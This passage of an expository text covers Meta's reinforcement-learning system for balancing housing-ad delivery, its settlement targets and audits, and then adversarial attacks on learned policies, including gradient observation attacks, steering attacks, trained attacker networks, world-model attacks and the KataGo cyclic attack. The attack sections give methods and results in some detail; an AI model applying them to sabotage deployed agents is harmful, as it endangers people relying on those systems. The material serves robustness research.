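variance = ½ Σ_g |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|,

where the sum runs over groups g. Suppose the eligible shares for men and women are (0.5, 0.5) and the delivered shares are (0.4, 0.6). The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would restore the balance. Without the ½, each misplaced impression would count twice, as a surplus for women and a shortage for men.

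Meta calculates the eligible share by weighting each person in the audience by the number of ads of any kind they received in the previous 30 days. If half the audience are men but those men received 60% of the ads, the eligible share for men is 0.6. People who rarely open the app therefore count for little. The measure is a form of group parity within the audience the advertiser chose, so an ad can match a skewed audience exactly and still score zero.

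Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It has no record of race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code using census statistics, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It classifies people as Black, Hispanic, White or other. It also applies differential privacy, adding random noise to the totals before using them so that nobody can identify an individual from them.

### How the controller works

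VRS intervenes just before the auction. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) models it as a Markov decision process with one step for each pairing of a user and a housing ad.

The *state* has two parts. The first is a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a person's behaviour on the platform. Meta learns it from click records and leaves out any feature that directly contains or derives from gender or race. The second is the direction of the ad's current disparity. For gender, this is a single sign, which is negative if women have so far received less than their eligible share. For race, there is one sign per category. The policy does not receive the size of the disparity, so it reacts the same way to a gap of one point as to a gap of twenty.

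The *action* is to raise the ad's bid or leave it alone. A raise multiplies the bid by a fixed factor, large enough that it would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.6 would raise the ad's score with the second user from 10 cents to 16, above the rival's 15. In another version, the policy lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.

The *reward* arrives only after a batch of k impressions. It is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. Suppose k is 10 and women are underserved. If seven impressions go to women and three to men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

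The feedback arrives late, and the learner gets only the ten embeddings and the batch's total reward of 4, plus privacy noise, not which seven people were women. Meta therefore trains a neural network to assign each person a value so that the ten values add up to the batch's reward. Many assignments could fit one batch, but a consistent pattern emerges over thousands of batches. Each impression contributes +1 or −1 to the reward, so the best value for a given embedding is the chance that the person belongs to the underserved group minus the chance that they don't. If people with a certain embedding are women 80% of the time, the value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the policy raises the bid. At 30% the value is −0.4, and it doesn't. Meta never gives the policy anyone's gender, but the policy's bids in effect depend on an estimate of it.

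Timmaraju and colleagues treat the task as close to a *contextual bandit*, a simpler problem in which the learner's action in one situation does not affect the situations that follow. They argue that raising a bid does not change who opens the app next, and that the measured disparity stays fixed until the batch ends. The policy can therefore choose the best action for each user separately, without estimating long-run returns. The main difference from an ordinary bandit is the batched reward.

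Over a longer period, the actions do affect the state. Each batch updates the disparity, and the sign of the disparity determines whom the policy favours next. This feedback loop counteracts the error, whereas the patrol in the previous section reinforced its initial error by going wherever its own records were largest.

Meta trained the policy offline on simulated auctions with randomly adjusted bids. In these data, women might have been underserved in more batches than men were. To keep this imbalance from introducing a new bias, Meta added a mirror image of every batch, with the signs flipped and the reward recalculated. Separate policies for gender and race vote on each bid, and a tie leaves the bid unchanged.

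### Results in simulation and in use

Meta tested both versions in simulation and in a two-week live experiment. The outcome was the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, among ads with at least 300 impressions. Timmaraju and colleagues report how far that share fell compared with a control group:

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
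| Raise bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raise or lower bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These reductions are relative, so a fall of 76% would take the share of ads above the threshold from, say, 25% to 6%. Meta attributes the weaker live results to the overhead of running the system in production and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions. Other fairness methods tested only in simulation, including most of those in the previous section, may also perform worse when deployed.

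Lowering bids helped a good deal, but it worked by making the ad less likely to appear to people in the overserved group. That reduction still counts fully as an improvement under the variance measure.

### What the reviewer checked

The settlement sets targets for Meta's *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10%. A second set of targets uses a 5% limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. From the end of that year, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within the 10% limit for gender, and 81.0% for race. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the targets were 90.2% and 80.1%.

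The consulting firm Guidehouse had to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. The table's coverage figures for the larger ads come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2023) and its reports of October 2023 and October 2024.

| Ads with over 1,000 impressions | Final target | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
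|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, within 5% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 68.8% |

Meta met the targets that applied in each of these periods, though the early 2023 targets were lower than the final ones. In mid-2024, about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial disparity above 10%, which the settlement permits.

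For each ad, Guidehouse received one row of data containing a scrambled identifier, the impressions for each group in the eligible and actual audiences, and the variance that Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from those counts, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts themselves, which Guidehouse couldn't check because it had no records of individual users or impressions. Imana and colleagues add that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

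To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse created a synthetic population of about 10,000 people from census surnames and ZIP codes, and both companies processed the same data. The privacy noise cut coverage for race at the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%, so on average it made Meta look worse than it was. For one made-up ad, the variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across 30 runs on identical data.

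The method of estimating race mattered more. Meta assigns a person to a racial category if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse raised that cutoff to 60%, without adding any privacy noise, coverage fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. Guidehouse accepted the 50% cutoff because it is standard in research and industry. The ads in this exercise were artificial, and the effect on real ads could be much smaller. Still, because coverage is so sensitive to the cutoff, it is more useful for tracking Meta's progress over time than for judging how fair its ad delivery is at any moment.

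Meta also measures only a sample of each eligible audience. In Guidehouse's October 2023 exercise, coverage for race at the 5% threshold was 39.2% when measured on the whole invented audience and 43.6% when measured on Meta's samples. A year later, Guidehouse calculated the largest effect that undersized samples and uncounted impressions could have had on the real data, and found it was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

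The agreement limited the review to compliance with the coverage targets, so Guidehouse did not have to determine whether more people had seen housing ads. Meta must hand over whatever is "necessary to verify compliance" with those targets. If Guidehouse and Meta disagree about what that includes and talks fail, the Justice Department and Meta must take the dispute to court.

### What the targets leave out

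The targets are based on impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible shares of men and women are equal, the ad's variance is zero, although it reached 100 times as many men as women.

They also allow *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by reducing what the better-served group gets. Suppose the earlier ad, with eligible shares of one half, had 400 impressions among men and 600 among women. Meta could bring the variance from 0.1 to zero by adding 200 impressions for men or by removing 200 from women, but the second option would give men no additional impressions.

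Every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards coverage, so Meta could meet a target with small ads without changing how it delivers the largest ones. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads to estimate how much this might matter, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% threshold. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers present this as a hypothetical case that the agreement allows. A reviewer could check whether it is happening by comparing the sizes of ads that meet the threshold with those that don't.

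Gender and race also have separate targets, which can hide a gap for people in a particular combination of groups. If an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and Meta shows an ad only to the Black men and the White women, in equal amounts, the ad's variance is zero for both gender and race, even though no Black woman sees it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, lists this problem among the system's faults, along with the lack of any protection by disability or national origin. Her explainer, written for the advocacy group Upturn, otherwise draws on the analysis by Imana and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence.

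### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues adapted paired testing to measure VRS itself. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records, with 7,500 people in each combination of Black or White and male or female. Because Meta does not report the race of the people an ad reaches, the team arranged the audiences so that a person's location indicated it. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two attributes and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

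VRS reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% for all 18 ads without VRS and below 10% for all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, since 15 of the 18 ads without VRS were already below 5%.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in these figures. They had no access to Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with VRS. Those ads were bound to be close to their own average. But the average could match them all well only if VRS steered very different ads towards a similar audience. The ads that ran without VRS were also far from that average.

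With VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. This is probably because a fixed budget buys less when the system outbids rivals for some people and passes up others it could have reached cheaply. At least for the hair product ad, which normally goes mostly to Black women, levelling down occurred in practice, with both groups losing reach in four of six comparisons.

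The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The two versions of each ad went to different people so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but this means they may have faced different competition. The ads also ran for only one day, which is short for a system that takes a few hours to start working. In Meta's own live test, the results took about two weeks to settle. A large housing campaign that runs for a month might lose more or less reach than these ads did.

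The researchers then tried a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, *budget-splitting* reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. They concluded that the extra cost comes from Meta's design and that balanced delivery does not require it.

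Budget-splitting has problems too. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions if one group is more expensive to reach, and the number of campaigns multiplies with each added trait. Housing advertisers can't split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender and they rarely know the race of their audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. But Meta uses those estimates only to produce group totals, and running separate campaigns would require it to sort individual users by race, which the privacy protections in VRS are meant to prevent. The experiment is strong evidence that Meta could get a better result for the same money, though perhaps with less privacy for users.

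Meta's own account of the system, a post by Austin last updated in December 2023, predates these experiments. It cites the reviewer's confirmation that Meta had met the agreed standards and describes industry approaches to fairness as "still evolving". Imana and colleagues do not dispute that VRS reduces variance, but they object that the agreed standards ignore how many people see an ad and what that costs.

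### Delivery without binding targets

The settlement covers only housing ads. To test other categories, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under different labels. Black users received 43–44% of its delivery when it was labelled as a housing ad and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, not far below the 60–65% they received with VRS off. The test used one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version of VRS for job and credit ads corrects much less than the housing version, which has court-approved targets.

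That comparison became more important in 2026 because court oversight was due to end on June 27, according to the Justice Department's January 2023 announcement of the coverage targets. Meta has to run VRS and report on it only while the agreement is in force, though the two sides could have asked the court to amend the agreement. The department's case page was last updated in January 2025, so it doesn't show whether oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta still holds housing ads to the same targets.

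## Attacks that alter what the policy observes

In an observation attack, someone deliberately introduces errors into what the policy observes, unlike the skew in Meta's ad delivery, which nobody planned. The attacker usually has to keep the change to each input within a limit ε. The first such attacks on neural-network policies date from 2017 and used methods from research on image classifiers almost unchanged. Later attacks exploit the fact that a policy makes a sequence of decisions, and often do much more damage within the same limit.

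### The gradient attack

Training an image classifier relies on a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of J with respect to the image, ∇J, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The *fast gradient sign method* shifts every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇J).

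The frames a policy observes are not labelled with correct actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the policy plays well and used its most probable action as the label. If a* is that action given the unaltered observation o, the loss is J = −log π(a* | o), and raising it makes a* less likely.

A deep Q-network (DQN) policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in the input rarely changes that choice, so the gradient needed for the attack is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, the researchers converted the Q-values into probabilities, giving actions with higher Q-values higher probabilities, but the policy still took the action with the highest Q-value.

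A linear example shows why tiny input changes can be enough to change a policy's action. Suppose a robot brakes whenever a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs is positive, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. On the current frame the sum is 0.1, so the robot brakes. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by ε and raises each input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the sum by 0.01ε, so together they lower it by 100ε. If ε is just above 0.001, the sum becomes negative and the robot does not brake.

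Random noise of the same size would barely move the sum, because most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift from 10,000 random changes is 0.01ε × √10,000 = ε, so at ε = 0.001 the sum moves by about 0.001, a hundredth of the margin. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and the Atari policies in these experiments took 28,224 inputs (four frames of 84 × 84 pixels). Neural networks often behave as if they were linear when their inputs change only slightly.

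Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more in many cases. DQN policies were the most vulnerable. Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that very small changes easily fooled a Pong policy trained with the A3C algorithm.

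An ordinary image file stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step is about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, which is too small to see, and rounding would remove it when the altered frame is converted to that format. The attacker would therefore have to insert the change after the conversion.

Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels instead of spreading it over all of them. For a given ε, this did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on one policy were weaker against other policies trained for the same game, especially those trained with a different algorithm, but in most games they still lowered the return significantly.

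### Timing and steering

The basic gradient attack treats each frame separately and alters all of them. Many of those changes are wasted. In Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the gap between the policy's most and least probable actions,

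c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s),

exceeded a threshold. A large gap in a well-trained policy suggests that the choice matters. At those moments the attack pushed the policy towards its least preferred action.

The researchers tested this on five Atari games with ε = 0.007, a little under two brightness levels. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking every step. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since an episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, too many to search. A better choice of steps might lower the return as much with fewer attacks.

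Their second tactic, the *enchanting attack*, steers the agent to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, and uses those to find a better plan. Next, the attacker alters the current frame so that the agent takes the plan's first action. After observing the result, the attacker plans again.

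In three of the five games, this brought the agent to the target more than 70% of the time, for targets up to 40 steps ahead. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the video predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets with random actions and measured whether the agent reached them, not how much return it lost. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent to states that are easy to reach, which may or may not include disastrous ones.

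An attacker who forces the worst action at each step can miss the most damaging plan. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction where, without further interference, going straight on returns 10, turning right 9 and turning left 4. A short-sighted attacker forces the left turn, which lowers the robot's return by 6. But the left turn leads to an empty car park, where nothing worse can happen. The right turn leads to a canal path, where one more wrong action puts the robot in the water, which scores −50. A better attacker forces the right turn, although it lowers the return by only 1 at first. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, sorted the existing step-by-step attacks into four types and proved that each can miss the strongest attack.

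### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the problem formally as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one element, B, to an ordinary decision process:

(S, A, B, R, P, γ).

For each true state s, B(s) is the set of observations the attacker may show the policy, such as every observation within ε of the true one. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them. The policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the next state still depends on s and that action.

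Now hold the policy fixed, as it would be after deployment. From the attacker's point of view, the policy is just part of the environment. The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows, and the next state follows with probability

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a).

Whenever the policy receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so under mild conditions a best attacker exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. In a small problem, the attacker can compute the policy's worst-case return exactly by repeating the update

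V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

until the values settle, which Zhang and colleagues prove they will. In a large problem, it can train a neural network with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The defender's problem is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that such a policy may not exist under attack. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next, and state 3 leads back to state 1. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99 and no attack, the best policy returns 100 from every state. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The table gives each policy's return under the worst attack.

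| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The ordinary policy earns nothing because the attacker shows it state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in any other state. The coin-flip policy ignores the observation, so the attacker cannot affect it. No deterministic policy earns at least 50 from all three states, so randomness can help the defender. No single policy is best from every state either, because only a policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from state 2, and that policy earns nothing from state 1.

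The same paper proves a limit on what an attacker can take away. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause, measured by total variation distance (the most that the probability of any set of actions can change). The loss of expected return is then at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. For the coin flip, D is zero and so is the loss. Several robust training methods build on this result by penalising policies whose actions change too much when the observation changes slightly. As a guarantee, however, the bound is often too loose to use. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 0.01, it limits the loss to 1.82 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99 it gives 198, although the return can't exceed 100.

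These results concern policies that use only the current observation. Memory can help, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. In a small grid world, their attacker shifted the agent's observed position by one cell, which repeatedly sent it into a trap. The agent's policy was a table computed without a neural network, so the weakness did not come from a network misreading its input. A policy with eight memory states, computed against the same attacker, almost eliminated the damage.

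### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The 2021 paper also trained attackers for larger problems. Its attacker is a second neural network that learns by trial and error which changes lower the victim's return. The attack is black-box, but it requires running the victim and observing the rewards.

Sun and colleagues split the attack into two parts. A *director* learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities, and an *actor* uses the victim's weights to find the change in the observation that pushes those probabilities furthest in that direction. The director has far fewer options to explore than an attacker that learns to change pixels directly, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions but each observation has thousands of pixels. In theory, the best director still produces the strongest possible attack.

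The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for four simulated walking robots, as reported by Sun and colleagues. The budgets apply to normalised sensor readings. The step-by-step attack, from the 2020 paper, searches at each step for the change that leads to the lowest-valued action.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Step-by-step attack | Learned, black-box | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
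| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The step-by-step attack made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop. The learned attacks made them move backwards, so their returns became negative. An auditor who tried only random noise on Ant, with the same budget, would have reported a loss of 7%.

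The difference was even greater in Atari games. A DQN policy for Pong scored 21, the maximum, without an attack. With ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step, a gradient attack lowered the score to −10, and the director and actor lowered it to −21, the minimum. The black-box attacker, which had to choose a value for every pixel, learned almost nothing in the same number of training steps, and the policy still scored 20. That result alone would have made the policy seem nearly invulnerable. In Road Runner, with ε = 0.0005, the return fell from 46,278 to 17,012 under the gradient attack and to 0 under the director and actor. The director and actor had only a small advantage in Freeway, where, with ε = 0.0003, the score fell from 34 to 12 under the gradient attack and to 9 under the director and actor.

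### Agents with a learned world model

Many newer agents contain a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. Dreamer agents learn largely by practising inside these predictions. The internal state also retains information from earlier frames, so an altered image can affect decisions after the images return to normal.

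Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks, 10 with a robot arm and 10 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing a pole. The attacker had full access to the weights. The researchers used gradient attacks with five different aims:

- changing the action probabilities
- making the actions more random
- lowering the agent's estimate of its future reward
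- shifting its internal state
- making that state conflict with the model's own prediction

R2-Dreamer was the most robust agent on average. On the control tasks, it scored 0.93 out of 1 without an attack. Averaged over a range of budgets, it scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. On the robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 98% without an attack, 87% under noise and 47–65% under attack.

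Lowering the value estimate was the most damaging aim in 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, and making the actions more random was the most damaging in 28. Changing the action probabilities, the aim closest to the original gradient attack, was the most damaging in only 12. An audit that used this aim alone would have overestimated robustness in the other 68. A trained Dreamer agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, but attacking the estimate probably works because both depend on the same internal state, so a change that corrupts one also corrupts the other.

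The researchers also varied which frames they attacked on four of the control tasks. The scores below are for R2-Dreamer, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12.

| Frames altered | Random noise | Attack on the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.442 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.678 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.737 |
| Every second frame | 0.922 | 0.678 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.954 | 0.890 |
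| Every sixth frame | 0.962 | 0.940 |

*ARB4WM* attributes the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. That is plausible, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls over early loses more future reward. The results for evenly spaced attacks suggest that clean frames help the agent recover. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, did as much damage by attacking a quarter of the frames as by attacking every frame. They used different agents and tasks, but they also attacked when the policy strongly preferred one action. Altering every fourth frame is a poor test of what an attacker who waits for such moments could do.

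On one control task, the team used changes computed on one agent to attack the others. With budgets up to 0.16, changes computed on the most effective source agent left the others with average scores of about 0.23. All four agents had similar designs and were trained the same way, which probably helped the attacks transfer.

Compressing each image as a JPEG or smoothing it with a median filter restored some of the lost performance. The benefit shrank when the attacker took the filter into account. Filtering recovered the most performance in a plate-sliding task and the least in a pole-balancing task, where it may blur the thin pole that the agent needs to see.

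*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attack by searching over attack types, budgets and numbers of optimisation steps. The search starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, and a language model proposes new ones based on the results. The targets were trained DreamerV3 agents for 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks. The table gives the average drop in reward, normalised so that tasks are comparable.

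| Search method | Atari | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.446 | 0.352 |
| Feedback-based search adapted from earlier work | 0.497 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.682 |

The search also chose the budget, so these figures don't correspond to a single ε, and some of the gain could come from larger changes. WMAttack also took about twice as long as the other methods on the control tasks. It isn't clear which part of the system produces its advantage. In a separate comparison on Atari, removing both the starting suggestions and the feedback reduced the final drop only from 0.665 to 0.615. But the best type of attack differed between Atari and the control tasks, which is a good reason not to rely on one fixed attack.

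### Whether a real attacker would bother

An attacker who can edit a robot's camera feed has no obvious reason to calculate a tiny change to every pixel. They could send the robot black frames or replay yesterday's footage of an empty street. With slightly deeper access, they could send commands straight to the motors.

One reason to keep changes small and rare, given by Lin and colleagues, is to avoid detection. A simple fault check would catch black frames, and a replayed video would soon stop matching the wheel sensor readings. A slightly altered image still matches the other sensors' readings, and the recording looks normal to an investigator. This argument is weaker for the smallest changes. A change of 0.0002 is lost in conversion to an ordinary image, so the attacker must already be inside the robot's software, where they could probably alter the motor commands and the logs too.

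Zhang and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) also treat the attacker as a stand-in for sensor error. A GPS reading may be wrong by a few metres, and a policy that copes with the worst error of that size will cope with any other. They restrict B(s) to errors of a realistic size, because an attacker who could show the policy anything would make the problem trivial. But a policy that fails in the worst case may still handle ordinary noise well, so worst-case returns are a poor predictor of how a robot will perform with a dusty lens. Random noise at the budgets above had no effect on the Pong policy and little on Ant, though it reduced Hopper's return by a third.

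Other attackers can't directly alter the policy's input data. Huang and colleagues suggest that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. Such marks would have to work from many distances and angles, so digital experiments alone can't show how effective they would be.

Policies also fail under changes large enough for an ordinary image to store, which weakens the objection. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested DQN policies while letting each pixel change by at most 1/255, or one brightness step. Someone intercepting an uncompressed camera feed could insert a change of that size. A ten-step gradient attack lowered the score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

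## Attacks through the behaviour of other agents

Every attack in the previous section requires the ability to edit the policy's inputs. Most people who encounter a deployed policy can't do that, but they can influence what it observes through their behaviour. A pedestrian, for example, changes the delivery robot's camera images by choosing where to stand. An *adversarial policy* is an agent trained to behave in ways that make a particular victim fail in an environment they share. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such agents in games between two simulated robots.

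### The frozen victim

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the attacker's action a_α and the victim's action a_ν. Now freeze the victim's policy π_ν. From the attacker's side, the next state follows with probability

P_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) P(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν),

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. The victim has become part of the environment, as it did for the observation attacker of Zhang and colleagues, and the attacker again has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve. It doesn't need the victim's weights, only many chances to play against it. Freezing is realistic, according to Gleave and colleagues, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it, so that no new faults appear. This also gives an attacker a fixed target to practise on.

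Another team had trained the victim robots by *self-play*, in which a policy learns by playing against current or older copies of its opponents. The victims trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, and each attacker trained for 20 million. The attacker's reward depended only on the result, and was positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where the first player to fall loses, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other sumo victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45%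 of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Perhaps any strange opponent would have confused the robots. The team tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp, and these won less than 1% of the time in the sumo and running games. (In a penalty shoot-out they won 30–50%, so strangeness alone explains more there.)

### Why a blinded victim does better

To find out how the attacker was winning, the researchers blinded the runner to the blocker's position by replacing that reading with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else. The table shows how often the blocker won.

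| Blocker | Runner that sees the blocker | Blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner defeated the attack almost completely. This would not have happened if the attacker had been winning by getting in the way, so the attack must work through what the runner observes. Blinding is no defence in general, though, because the blinded runner does much worse against a normal blocker. More information never hurts an ideal reasoner, which can ignore what it doesn't need, but a trained network may not have learned to do this.

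The table also shows *non-transitivity*. In a transitive game, players can be ranked so that a better one does better against every opponent. Here, the adversarial blocker does better than the other blocker against the runner that can see, but far worse against the blinded runner. No single ranking fits both columns, so a policy's record against normal opponents is weak evidence of how it will do against an unusual one.

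Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Even when the retraining included normal games, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. But it won by lying down and tripping the runner, a more physical attack that might be harder to improve on. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign for repeated retraining.

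These robots were not very good at their games, so the results left open whether a much stronger policy would have the same problem.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a good test of these attacks because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the research began, learned mostly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

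Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker from random weights to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Its training method was much the same as KataGo's, with two main changes. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, the attacker trained first against early, weak versions and faced stronger ones as it improved.

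The first attacker exploited the computer scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the attacker was ahead under those rules, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found something more serious, now called the *cyclic attack*:

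1. The attacker builds a group of stones in an area KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures all of it.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

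Training the cyclic attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to play well beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions where KataGo missed the correct move even with 1 billion visits.

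The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. This is the same non-transitivity as in the robot games, except that the agent being attacked is now superhuman. Earlier work by Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would have made this result unlikely.

People can also use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

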